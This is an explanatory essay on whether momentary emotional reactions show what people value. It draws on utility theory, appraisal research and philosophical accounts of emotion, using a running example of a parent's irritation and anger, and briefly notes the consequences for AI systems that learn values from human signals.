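# Are momentary emotional reactions valid evidence of what people value?

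## Feeling, valuing and what would count as evidence

People react emotionally to events as they happen, form considered opinions of them, remember them and choose whether to repeat them. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and, more recently, builders of AI systems have used all of these responses to work out what people value. They disagree about how much weight to give the momentary reaction, which is the feeling a person has, reports or shows during an event or right after it.

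When people's momentary feelings agree with their later judgments, it hardly matters which one a researcher uses, but the two sometimes conflict. Suppose a parent spends the evening with a small child. Dinner ends up on the floor, bedtime runs an hour late, and at seven o'clock the parent would report feeling irritable. At ten a friend asks which part of the day was the most worthwhile, and the parent names the evening with the child. This reaction isn't unusual. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, found that people get relatively little pleasure from time with their children but still think of it as rewarding. The parent might be deceiving themselves at ten, or the irritation at seven might just be noise. Before choosing between these explanations, a researcher should ask whether the two reports are about the same thing.

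### Emotion, mood, values and well-being

Affect is the general term for how good or bad, and how aroused, a person feels, and it includes both emotions and moods. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, the psychologist James Russell (2003) describes a mood as a state of feeling good or bad, energised or drained, that the person hasn't attributed to a cause. Once the person attributes it to something, an emotional episode begins. Russell adds that the attribution can be wrong, because people have no direct access to what caused the state. For example, a parent may blame a child for an irritation that began in an earlier meeting. Psychologists call a feeling integral when the thing being judged produces it, and incidental when it carries over from something else.

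Even an integral emotion can have a narrow object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains that emotions are usually about something, whereas moods seem not to be, though some philosophers reply that a mood is about the whole world. If the parent is irritated about the food on the floor, treating that irritation as a reaction to the evening requires a further inference, and treating it as a reaction to the child requires a much larger one.

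An evaluative judgement is a person's considered view of how good, important or worthwhile something is. The parent's answer at ten is one example. Values are more lasting. They are what a person cares about and uses to judge actions and outcomes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts basic values into ten broad types, writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values apply across situations, serve as standards, and have an order of importance that differs from person to person. He also ties values closely to affect, because activating a value arouses feeling. But hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, is only one of the ten types, and it competes with the rest. So on this theory a pleasant feeling is one of the things a person may value, and some people rank it low.

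Samuel Scheffler proposed four conditions for valuing something. On his account, a person who values opera believes that it is worthwhile, is prone to various emotions about it depending on the context, experiences those emotions as fitting, and tends to treat facts about opera as reasons to act. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes this account but argues that the belief is unnecessary. His example is Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time, moves to Munich, and gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship. Rafael plans around the matches, feels frustrated when Spain scores against Germany, and sees nothing inappropriate in his frustration. When asked, he still denies that football is a worthy pursuit, but Kubala thinks he values it anyway. Conversely, someone can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and have no emotional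 investment in them.

If this is right, emotions are part of valuing, which is a strong reason not to discard momentary reactions but a much weaker reason to take them at face value. Rafael's frustration is unpleasant, but it is a sign that he cares, because an indifferent spectator would have felt nothing when Spain scored. Anyone who mistook his displeasure for dislike would draw the opposite conclusion. Valuing also involves a pattern of emotions across different contexts, and one reaction is a small sample of that pattern. The parent who snaps at bath time would also be frightened by a high fever and proud of a first sentence. The parent may well be ashamed of having snapped, in which case the irritation fails Scheffler's test of fittingness, a condition that Kubala keeps.

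People can enjoy things they don't value and value things they don't enjoy, because feeling and valuing have different functions. Pleasure and pain regulate what a person does right now. Food tastes good to someone who is hungry and stops tasting good once they are full, but their values don't change during the meal. A value has to stay steady through such swings to serve as a standard. *Have a good day!* (Kreiss and Schnell, 2022) gives a sense of how much the two differ in daily life. Five times a day for a week, 62 students in Austria reported what they were doing and rated how pleasant and how meaningful it was from 0 to 5. Television averaged 3.84 for pleasantness and 1.61 for meaning, while studying averaged 2.62 and 2.93. Across more than 1,800 reports, the two ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.44. Some of that correlation may come from the wording, since one of the five items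 on the meaning scale, "It fulfils me", is close to a description of a feeling.

Well-being is different again because it concerns what is good for a person, and people can value things that are not good for them. The OECD (2025), which sets standards for its member countries' statistics, divides subjective well-being into affect, life evaluation (a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). It treats subjective well-being as one part of a broader well-being that also includes health, income, safety and social connections. Extreme cases show the gap between well-being and values most plainly. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) mention people who give their lives for a cause, and Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine" that guarantees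 lifelong happiness to users, who never realise their experiences are unreal. A person who refuses to use the machine must care about something besides feeling happy.

### Four utilities and an integral

Economists have their own word for how much an outcome is worth to someone, which is utility, and it has meant more than one thing. For Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century it meant pleasure and pain. In modern economics it means the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that economists had dropped the older meaning too quickly, and they separated several quantities that the one word had covered. Four of them matter here. (They write "instant utility" for what is here called moment utility.)

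| Utility | What it is | In the parent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Moment utility | How good or bad the experience feels at one instant | A low rating at seven o'clock |
| Remembered utility | How good or bad the past episode seems as a whole | The answer at ten to "how pleasant was it?" |
| Predicted utility | What the person believes an outcome will feel like | The morning's hope of a cheerful bath time |
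| Decision utility | The weight of the outcome in a choice | Turning down drinks to be home by six |

The table does not include the parent's remark that the evening was the most worthwhile part of the day. Kahneman and colleagues measure remembered utility by asking how much pleasure or displeasure an episode contained, which is different from asking how worthwhile it was.

To show that these quantities can differ, they describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each shock makes the patient gasp and pull back a hand, but by the next morning the patient has forgotten it. The patient therefore has no preference between the toasters, so their decision utility is equal even though their moment utility is very different. People with ordinary memories are less extreme, but their later ratings of an episode still follow its most intense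 moment and its ending (the peak-end rule) much more closely than its length.

If remembered utility can be wrong, there must be some standard for it to be wrong by. Kahneman and colleagues propose total experienced utility, which adds up the moments. For an episode that runs from time 0 to time T, with moment utility u(t) at each instant,

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

This is the area between the curve of feeling and the zero line, with time spent below the line counting as negative. They derive the formula from axioms that make its assumptions explicit. The scale needs a true zero, a state that feels neither good nor bad, so that adding a neutral half-hour to an episode leaves its total unchanged. An improvement in feeling at any instant must never lower the total. Replacing one stretch of an episode with a better one must improve the whole, whatever came before or after. Together with a technical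 condition on continuity, these requirements give a slightly weaker result than the formula above, namely that total utility ranks episodes by the integral of v(u(t)), where v is some non-decreasing function with v(0) = 0. Integrating the raw ratings also requires equal differences between ratings to represent equal differences in feeling, so that a step from 1 to 2 is as large as a step from 6 to 7.

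That last requirement is easy to overlook, but it can change whether the evening counts as good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parent spends an hour and a half at −1 and half an hour at +4, when the child falls asleep on their shoulder. The raw integral is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5, a mildly good evening. But suppose the parent gives high ratings easily, and the feeling they rate +4 is only 2.5 times as strong as the irritation. The total is then −1.5 + 1.25 = −0.25, a mildly bad evening with the same ratings. The unpleasant part lasts three times as long, so the pleasure has to be more than three times as intense to outweigh it.

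The scale must also stay constant between the episodes being compared. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this fails for radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. The order of moments doesn't affect the total either, so an evening that starts in chaos and ends in calm has the same total as the same evening in reverse. Yet earlier experiences affect later ones, as when a strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues reply that any such effect must already show up in how the walk feels at the time, so order adds nothing further. The momentary ratings therefore have to capture everything relevant about the experience.

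The more serious limitation for the question of values is that u(t) is a single number that doesn't record what the feeling was about. Irritation at the child and irritation left over from the office lower the total by the same amount. This is reasonable in a measure of how the evening felt, but it makes the total a poor guide to what the parent thinks of the child. Kahneman and colleagues restrict their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant criterion, and they say that these cases do not cover all human outcomes. A colonoscopy is a good candidate, and a much better one than an evening with one's child, because hardly anyone wants anything from the experience itself except less pain.

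### What makes a feeling evidence

A signal is evidence that a person values something if the signal is more likely when they value it than when they do not. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence that the person does not value the thing. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

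Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer is 80 per cent confident that the parent values these evenings, which is odds of 4 to 1. Tired adults with small children are often irritable whatever they value, so irritation might show up on 60 per cent of evenings among parents who value them and 70 per cent among parents who do not. The ratio of these rates is 6/7, so seeing irritation lowers the observer's confidence from 80 to about 77 per cent. Suppose instead that a work trip cancels the evening and the parent is visibly disappointed. If 70 per cent of parents who value the evenings would react that way, and only 20 per cent of the others, the ratio is 3.5 and confidence rises from 80 to about 93 per cent. Both reactions are momentary and unpleasant, but the disappointment is much stronger evidence about whether the parent values the evenings.

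Weak evidence can add up. Ten irritable evenings, each with a ratio of 6/7, would lower the observer's confidence to about 46 per cent if the evenings were independent of one another given what the parent values. But they may well not be. If a bad month at work caused all ten, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, and an observer who counts them as ten will lower their confidence much too far.

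A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it tracks what the researcher wants to know about. The five items on the meaning scale that Kreiss and Schnell used agree well with one another: the scale's Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as agreement increases, was 0.87. This agreement cannot show whether the items capture what the students value in a lasting way. Validity also depends on how a measure is used. A parent's rating of irritation at seven o'clock may be an excellent measure of how that moment felt but a poor measure of how much the parent cares about the child. In Kreiss and Schnell's study, 86 per cent of the variation in pleasantness lay between different moments in the same student's week, and only 14 per cent between students. A single reading of pleasantness is therefore good evidence about the situation but rather weak evidence about who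 the person is, though the pattern over many situations could be stronger evidence.

Researchers cannot observe a person's values directly, so every study uses a stand-in, and each stand-in needs an assumption. Benjamin and colleagues point out that economists who treat survey answers about happiness as a measure of what people want must assume that people's preferences and their measured well-being rank the alternatives in the same order. Benjamin and colleagues use choices as their stand-in, but acknowledge that social or moral pressure can make choices misleading too. Choices can also mislead when a person lacks memory, as in the case of the patient with the toasters. If Kubala is right about Rafael, sincere judgement can fail as well. So when a momentary feeling disagrees with one of these stand-ins, the disagreement alone does not show which is mistaken, and an investigator needs an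 independent reason to trust one over the other in that setting.

The same problem arises for a value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings, words or facial expressions. It would tend to arrange fewer evenings with the child if it learned from the parent's face at seven o'clock, but would tend to protect those evenings if it learned from the parent's answer at ten.

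## What appraisal theories say an emotion reports

Appraisal theories of emotion address what a feeling is about, which a rating of moment utility leaves out. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered the approach in the 1960s to explain why one event can produce different emotions in different people, or in the same person on different days. They argued that people's emotions depend on how they interpret an event, given what they care about. In the 1980s Ira Roseman, Klaus Scherer and others developed this idea into specific predictions about which interpretations produce which emotions. Roseman's predictions, for instance, depend on whether the person sees the event as fitting their motives, and whether they think they, someone else or circumstances caused it.

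Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, define appraisal as the process that detects and assesses what an event means for a person's well-being, that is, whether it satisfies or obstructs the person's concerns, which include needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs. The appraisal then shapes the other parts of the emotion, which are an urge to act, changes in the body, an expression and a conscious feeling. None of this has to be deliberate. Someone who smiles at an acquaintance and gets a cool look back registers at once that they are unwelcome.

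On this account, the same appraisals generally lead to the same emotion, even though the same event can lead to many emotions. This would let an observer reason backwards from the emotion to the appraisal, and from the appraisal to the concern behind it. That inference is difficult, however, because a concern is only one of the things that go into an appraisal.

### One fall, three emotions

Scherer divides appraisal into four checks, which *Conscious experience and emotion* phrases as questions. How relevant is the event to me? What are its consequences for my well-being and goals? How well can I cope with them? What does the event mean for my self-concept and for social norms and values? Scherer thinks the checks produce their results in this order, though some other appraisal theorists find a fixed order too restrictive.

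Suppose that during the chaotic bedtime described earlier, the child slips on a toy lorry on the stairs and gets up crying, with a lump on the forehead. The fall is relevant to the parent because it is sudden and involves their own child. The parent then considers the consequences and the cause. The child is hurt, and the parent believes that their partner saw the lorry and chose to leave it there. The parent can cope, since the lump looks minor and they can fetch a cold cloth and have words with the partner. In the parent's view, leaving the lorry there also broke the norm that people who live with a small child keep the stairs clear, and the parent is angry.

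A change in one belief can change the emotion. If the parent remembers stepping over the lorry at six o'clock and deciding to leave it until the morning, they feel guilty. The child, the lump and the parent's concern for the child are the same, but the parent now sees themselves as the cause and as having broken their own standards as well as other people's. A parent who pays no attention to the lorry and notices that the child is drowsy will relax if they put this down to the late hour. They will be afraid if they take it for a sign of concussion and can do nothing except wait for a doctor.

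These versions follow the profiles that Scherer predicted for each emotion. *Summary of Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, part of an online textbook, reproduces them. In his profile for hot anger, another person has intentionally caused an obstruction, the angry person has considerable power to respond, and someone has breached a social norm. Fear combines an obstruction with great urgency and very little power. In his profile for guilt, the person caused the event and violated their own standards. The outcome also serves the person's goals, much as leaving the lorry saved the parent some tidying.

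All three emotions are unpleasant, so an observer with only a rating of moment utility could not tell whether the parent blamed the partner, blamed themselves or expected worse to come.

### What a mistaken belief leaves intact

The parent could be wrong about who left the lorry on the stairs. Perhaps the partner did clear them, and the child carried the toy back up afterwards. The anger would then be unfair to the partner and misleading as evidence of the partner's carelessness, but it would still be good evidence that the parent wants the child to be safe. A lodger with no interest in the child could hold the same false belief and feel no anger. Correcting the parent's mistake about who caused the fall would redirect or end the anger without changing how much the child matters to the parent.

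Beliefs also affect how strong an emotion is. A parent who mistakes the lump for a fractured skull will be far more frightened than the injury warrants, but the child matters no more to them than before. Ranking a person's concerns by the intensity of their reactions is therefore risky. Someone who panics about missing a train but stays calm through a child's fever may have seen a dozen fevers and know what to do. Similarly, a parent at the office who hasn't heard about the fall feels nothing about it, but that doesn't mean they don't care.

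An observer who knows what the parent believes can therefore learn more from the same emotion. Suppose, with invented figures, that among people who blame the partner for the lorry, 80 per cent of those who care about the child get angry and 10 per cent of those who don't. If the observer knows that the parent blames the partner, anger has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of caring. Now suppose the observer knows only that a quarter of people in the parent's position blame the partner, whether or not they care about the child, and that the rest have a 10 per cent chance of being angry for some unrelated reason. Anger then occurs in 27.5 per cent of the people who care and 10 per cent of those who don't, so the ratio falls to 2.75.

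Even if we know a person's beliefs and can infer a concern from their emotion, that concern may not be a value. Concerns include passing needs and goals, so a parent's anger at a slow driver may show only that the parent wants to be home by six. Some emotions also mix several concerns. Moors and colleagues note that many events suit one concern and obstruct another. For example, a promotion might bring a better salary but fewer evenings at home, and a parent who feels uneasy about the offer may still want the job very much.

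Part of a feeling may not depend on goals. Scherer treats intrinsic pleasantness and whether an event helps with a goal as separate criteria. *Conscious experience and emotion* gives the example of a bar of chocolate, which can be pleasant in itself and still cause negative feelings in someone on a diet. Lazarus and Roseman left intrinsic pleasantness out of their lists of criteria. An event can also reactivate an appraisal that the person made long ago, which is one way for an emotion to persist against the person's own judgement. For example, a parent who once saw a bad fall may feel dread whenever the child climbs the stairs.

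### Testing the links

People differ in how they react to the same event. Scherer and Moors (2019), in *The Emotion Process*, report a survey in which more than 3,000 working adults in several countries imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. From a fixed list of emotions, 42.8 per cent chose anger, 38.3 per cent sadness, 23.8 per cent contempt and 14.2 per cent good humour, and many chose more than one. A person who expects to laugh presumably interprets the remarks differently from one who expects to be sad. But the percentages don't show how people interpreted the remarks, and they are consistent with any theory that allows people to differ.

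Studies that measure both appraisals and emotions are more informative. *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (Yeo and Ong, 2024) combined 2,634 effect sizes from 309 such studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions. Three-quarters of the links that theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. At that correlation, a single appraisal accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in an emotion. Several appraisals together should account for more, but an observer cannot infer any one of them from the emotion with much confidence.

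The table gives their average correlations for the three emotions in the example, and for joy. Brackets mark figures that were not statistically significant.

| Appraisal | Anger | Guilt | Fear | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is responsible | 0.37 | (−0.01) | (0.07) | (0.01) |
| I am responsible | (0.05) | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| I am under threat | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| I have control | −0.12 | (−0.05) | −0.30 | 0.39 |
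| It is relevant to my goals | 0.25 | (0.06) | 0.27 | (0.14) |
| It is consistent with my goals | −0.31 | −0.29 | (−0.11) | 0.56 |
| It is consistent with my values | 0.09 | (−0.02) | (−0.01) | 0.34 |

Blame separates anger from guilt, as in the story of the lorry. Holding someone else responsible is linked to anger but not to guilt, while holding oneself responsible is linked to guilt but not to anger. People who feel in control report less fear, as expected, but they also report slightly less anger, whereas Scherer's profile for anger has high control. The six studies that measured whether the situation suited the person's goals found that guilt was weaker on average when it did, contrary to Scherer's suggestion that guilt involves an outcome that serves one's goals.

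The rows on goals and values bear most directly on what an emotion reveals about a person's concerns, and the evidence in them is surprisingly weak. An event's relevance to someone's goals correlates only modestly with anger and fear, and not reliably with guilt or joy. This may be partly because researchers usually ask about events that mattered to the person, so relevance varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. Researchers have barely studied whether events are consistent with a person's own values. Each of the four correlations in the last row comes from two studies, and the one for anger is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if people get angry when events violate their ideals. Most of the evidence for appraisal theory therefore concerns blame, threat, control and goals, and very little of it tests whether emotions track lasting values.

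The results behind these averages also vary widely between studies. For the link between blaming others and anger, about 94 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the link may be strong in some settings and close to zero in others. Yeo and Ong had to leave out 420 reports that lacked the necessary statistics, so the 251 they included are a minority of the relevant literature.

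Another problem is the wording of the questions. Joy correlated most strongly with pleasantness, at 0.64, but one standard item for pleasantness is a question about how enjoyable the situation was. Anger correlated most strongly with the perception of an obstacle, at 0.48, and one of the questionnaires behind that figure includes a question about how frustrating the person found the situation. People who have just reported joy or anger can hardly give answers that don't match, so some of the correlation is between two descriptions of the same feeling.

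### What two self-reports cannot show

Even if the questions are perfectly worded, a correlation between a reported appraisal and a reported emotion does not show which came first. The parent may be angry because they blame the partner, or they may have already been tense and hungry and looked for someone to blame when the child fell. *Emotional reactions to climate change*, which compares four European countries, acknowledges this possibility and treats appraisals as the source of emotions only for simplicity. Most appraisal theorists accept that emotions can also shape appraisals. The direction matters to an observer, though, because anger carried over from the office reveals much less about how the parent values the child than anger at the fall does, even if the parent sincerely blames the partner.

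People may also report what they think ought to go together. Someone who believes that anger requires a culprit will tend to name one when describing an angry episode, even if they blamed no one at the time. Scherer and Moors raise this concern about studies that ask people to imagine or recall events. It applies to *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, where Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues asked participants to describe recent unpleasant situations with or without a particular component, such as an obstacle to a goal or someone else's responsibility. They found that blaming another person was specific to anger. Their method is a sharper test than a correlation across many emotions, but it still depends on participants' accounts of what they thought and felt.

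Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher can change how people interpret an event and then measure what they feel. Yeo and Ong compared experimental with correlational studies. The link between self-blame and guilt was even stronger in three experimental studies than in 18 correlational ones, and the link between blaming others and anger largely persisted in six. In 18 correlational studies, people were angrier about events that were more relevant to their goals (a correlation of 0.32), but this link nearly disappeared in five experimental studies. More control went with less anger in correlational studies but, as Scherer's profile predicts, with more anger in four experimental ones. This may be because people who feel in control in everyday life encounter fewer infuriating situations, whereas an experimenter can give everyone the same provocation and vary only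 their power to respond. However, there are few experiments, and some in Yeo and Ong's collection changed the emotion and measured the appraisal, so they cannot all count as evidence that appraisals cause emotions.

Asking people about their emotions during their ordinary day gives them less time to reconstruct their experience. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008) had 33 people record their emotions and appraisals nine times a day for two weeks. They tested the later theory Lazarus developed with Craig Smith, which pairs each emotion with a central theme, such as fear with danger or sadness with loss. The predicted pairs were more strongly linked than the others, but many appraisals were also related to emotions outside their predicted pairs, and the strength of the links differed from person to person. Nezlek and colleagues concluded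 that appraisals and emotions do not correspond one to one. A person's fear is therefore some evidence that they perceive a danger, but the strength of that evidence depends on the person.

Repeated reports also show the order in which appraisals and feelings occur. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* tested whether an appraisal at one moment predicted a change in feeling by the next. People who judged an event to be advantageous, or expected things to go well, felt more pleasant afterwards. Judging an event to be more relevant to one's motives was not followed by the predicted rise in arousal. People who thought someone else had caused an event later felt better and calmer, which the researchers had not predicted. Order in time is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, but something else in the person's day could still have produced both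 the appraisal and the later feeling.

### Constructed emotion

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett explains emotions differently. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain combines signals from the body with information about the surroundings and interprets them using concepts the person has learned from experience and from other people. Events therefore don't trigger a ready-made anger or fear. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* quotes her description of an emotion as "the brain's best guess". The brain constructs emotions from core affect, the mixture of pleasantness and arousal that also figures in Russell's account of mood. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of a person whose brain anticipates meeting a bear and the bad feelings an attack would bring,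 and categorises the resulting experience as fear.

Supporters of the theory point out that researchers have looked for a distinctive pattern for each emotion in the brain, face and body without finding a reliable one. In Barrett's view, the search was likely to fail because all instances of anger don't share a single state.

Much of the evidence for appraisal theory also fits Barrett's view. If people learn that the word "guilt" applies to things they have done wrong, they will report guilt and self-blame together, even if self-blame did not cause the feeling. Yeo and Ong's correlations are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two theories. Cultural differences are also open to both explanations. Moors and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others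 and feel anger. They attribute the difference to appraisal, but a constructionist could reply that the two groups had learned to use different concepts for an unpleasant, aroused state. The variation between individuals that Nezlek and colleagues observed is perhaps easier for Barrett to explain, since she doesn't expect the same appraisals to produce the same emotion in everyone.

Appraisal theorists reply that saying people construct emotions from context and knowledge is too vague to predict which emotion someone will have. Their own theories name the criteria that determine the emotion, so studies can show them to be wrong, as the results on control and guilt illustrate. Moors and colleagues also reject the criticism that appraisal is a slow, verbal calculation, because most appraisal theorists allow it to be fast, unconscious and perceptual. Their account doesn't depend on everyone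 using emotion words the same way, because Scherer and Moors treat naming the emotion as an optional last step, after the appraisal has already affected the body and the urge to act. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* raises a separate objection, that Barrett does not base her theory on rewards and punishers, which people and animals act to obtain or avoid. Without them, a theory explains less about what an emotion reveals of a person's goals.

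The disagreement changes how an observer should interpret the parent's anger on the stairs. If appraisal theorists are right, "angry" is a useful clue, and the observer should ask what the parent thinks happened, who they think was responsible and what they could do about it. The answers would help the observer separate the mistake about the lorry from the concern for the child. If Barrett is right, the observer should also ask how the parent slept and when they last ate, because tiredness or hunger may have caused much of the unpleasant feeling that the parent interpreted as anger at the partner. The word "angry" would also be a weaker clue, since another parent with the same concern might call a similar state worry or shame. The observer would learn more by following this parent over many evenings to see what usually happens when they call themselves angry.

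## Philosophical arguments about emotions as perceptions of value

When a parent gets angry with a partner who has done nothing wrong, the anger is mistaken in a way that a stomach ache can't be. Philosophers have asked what emotions must be if they can be right or wrong, and whether people can learn anything about value from having them. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum argue that emotions are judgements of value. Max Scheler, Ronald de Sousa, Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet compare them to perception. Michael Brady, Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni reject both accounts, and hold that an emotion must itself be supported by reasons before it can justify a belief.

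Deonna and Teroni's *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* explains that "value" in this debate refers to a property of a particular thing, such as the danger of a charging boar or the offensiveness of a remark. It does not refer to the ideals that guide a person's life, such as friendship or solidarity, which is what people usually mean by their values.

### Emotions as judgements

People give reasons for their emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing theories that reduce emotions to feelings, that someone who is angry can point to an insulting tone of voice, whereas nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. Judgements can also be justified, and they can be true or false, so it is natural to think that anger is the judgement that someone has wronged you. Solomon proposed this in the 1970s and restates it in *Philosophy and the Emotions* (Hatzimoysis, 2003).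 The judgements he has in mind need no deliberation or words. An animal judges whether something is worth chasing, and people constantly judge how their bodies are positioned. In his view, an emotion is a complex of such judgements. Resentment, for example, includes a judgement about the other person's status compared with one's own.

One objection to identifying emotions with value judgements is that people can make those judgements calmly. Deonna and Teroni point out that someone can judge that living in Tokyo is dangerous without being afraid of living there. Nussbaum partly answers this by restricting the relevant judgements to those about a person's own well-being. In *Emotions as Judgments of Value* (Nussbaum, 2012), she describes emotions as acknowledging that we need things we don't fully control, and starts from her experience of lecturing in Dublin while her mother was in hospital.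 A stranger could believe the same medical report about her mother and feel little, because the stranger's well-being did not depend on the outcome. Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* questions whether changing what the judgement is about can solve the problem. Being angry feels like something, and a judgement that one has been wronged seems more like a cause of that feeling than the feeling itself.

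### The frightened flyer

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite the person's own judgement. The standard example is a passenger who knows the flight is safer than the drive to the airport but is still afraid at take-off. If fear is the judgement that one is in danger, this passenger must judge both that the flight is dangerous and that it isn't.

In a chapter of Hatzimoysis's collection, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson find little sign that people who are afraid of flying make the extra judgement that it is dangerous. These people don't worry when their friends fly, and they don't buy insurance when they fly themselves. A judgement theorist could insist that they must believe in the danger because they are afraid, but this would make it true by definition that fear involves such a belief. D'Arms and Jacobson concede that some passengers who have panicked on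 planes before may instead be afraid of panicking again, which is reasonable to expect.

Nussbaum accepts that people can hold contradictory judgements at the same time. The philosopher Bennett Helm replies that this attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to them. A passenger who fears flying but believes it is safe is not confused like someone who sincerely asserts that aeroplanes are both safe and unsafe.

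Patricia Greenspan and Robert Roberts weaken the theory to avoid the contradiction. Greenspan holds that fear can involve a mere thought of danger, and Roberts holds that it involves construing the situation as dangerous, which a person can do without believing that it is. But D'Arms and Jacobson ask what evidence there is, besides the fear itself, that the passenger construes the flight as dangerous. Deonna and Teroni add that even this weaker theory requires a concept of danger, which a frightened baby or dog may not have.

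### Emotions as perceptions

Scheler argued in the 1910s that reason is as blind to values as the ear is to colours, and that people grasp values by feeling them. He distinguished this kind of feeling from emotional reactions such as anger, whereas Tappolet and others think emotions themselves are perceptual experiences of value. Deonna and Teroni illustrate the idea with a hunter who sees an indistinct shape, hears heavy breathing, and learns from the gamekeeper that a boar is about to attack. On the perceptual theory, the hunter's fear then reveals that the boar is dangerous, much as sight revealed its shape.

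Emotions, like perceptions, usually arise without a decision, have a distinctive feel, and can represent the world wrongly. Neither seems to require concepts, so the perceptual view can allow that babies and dogs have emotions. It can also easily explain recalcitrant emotions, which persist despite a conflicting belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after a person has measured them. The passenger's fear would be an illusion of the same kind. It conflicts with what they believe, but they don't hold two contradictory beliefs.

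This theory gives momentary reactions considerable weight as evidence. If a door looks blue, that is a reason to believe it is blue, unless something is wrong with the light or one's eyes. Similarly, feeling afraid of something would be a reason to believe it is dangerous, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The passenger has such evidence in the accident statistics, but someone who feels uneasy about a stranger may have no evidence besides the unease.

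### Reasons for fear and reasons for seeing

Helm objects that the analogy with illusion makes the passenger too rational. It isn't irrational to see a half-submerged stick as bent while knowing that it is straight, but there does seem to be something irrational about fearing a flight one knows to be safe. We also ask people why they are afraid and expect a reason. In D'Arms and Jacobson's example, someone frightened by a growling dog has a reason to calm down if it turns out to be a pug. Nobody has a reason to stop seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. If someone asks why the lines look unequal, the answer explains how vision works but doesn't justify seeing them that way.

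Perceptual theorists can reply that people can retrain their fears. A course for nervous flyers might help the passenger, whereas measuring the lines again won't change how they look, so it makes sense to demand improvement only in the fear. This explains why the passenger ought to take the course, but not so well why the fear is irrational tonight, when the passenger can do very little about it. *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013) instead compares recalcitrant emotion to weakness of will. Someone who takes another drink against their better judgement acts for a reason, such as the pleasure of drinking, but a worse one than the reasons against. The passenger might likewise be responding to the height and the turbulence, which are poor reasons for fear but not irrelevant ones. I find no poor but relevant reason of this kind in the case of the two lines.

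Deonna and Teroni think emotions differ from perceptions in more fundamental ways. A person can see a tomato's redness without any earlier awareness of it, but can't fear a dog without first seeing it, hearing it or believing something about it. Emotions can also be about things that nobody could perceive, as when a woman regrets the lack of justice in her country. And they depend heavily on a person's desires and concerns, while perception is relatively independent of them.

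According to the attitudinal theory, a rival to the perceptual theory, an emotion is an attitude that a person feels in the body. Fear is a felt readiness to neutralise something, and anger is a felt readiness to retaliate. If a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they are taking different attitudes to the same remark, and neither needs to represent it as funny or offensive. Michelle's irritation is still correct only if the remark was offensive. Milona (2021) defends the perceptual theory by extending the comparison with the senses. Sight and hearing are both forms of perception but represent different things, and amusement and anger could differ in the same way.

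Brady's objection concerns justification. Monteleone explains it with the example of a lion in a review of Brady's book *Emotional Insight*. Fear fixes a person's attention on the lion and prompts them to check whether it is dangerous. Once they notice its claws and teeth, their fear gives them no further reason to believe that the lion is dangerous. Brady concludes that the fear only stood in for the real reasons until the person could find them.

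Monteleone agrees that emotions hold our attention but doubts that they make us look for the truth. A dangerous driver who gets angry when honked at is probably looking for a way to blame the other person, and anger will help them find one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that an emotion will correct itself, but it also supports Brady's view that the emotion shouldn't settle the matter. In *Emotions are dangerous, they can't be proven wrong*, Brady recommends treating an emotion as a question to investigate.

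### Evidence about the world and evidence about the person

The dispute so far has been about whether fear is evidence of danger. Brady's argument doesn't apply to the separate question of whether fear is evidence of what the frightened person cares about. Roberts gives the example of a father who fears that a fire will hurt his daughter. An observer who can already see the fire learns nothing more about the danger from the father's fear, but may learn a good deal about his attachment to his daughter, which the observer couldn't learn by looking at the fire.

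An emotion can therefore be informative about a person even when it is mistaken, as the parent's anger was. The passenger's fear is poor evidence that the aeroplane is in danger, but it suggests that the passenger wants to stay alive. That isn't very informative, because nearly everyone does. It would be more revealing if the passenger were calm when flying alone and terrified when their children were on board, since the risk of a crash is the same on both flights.

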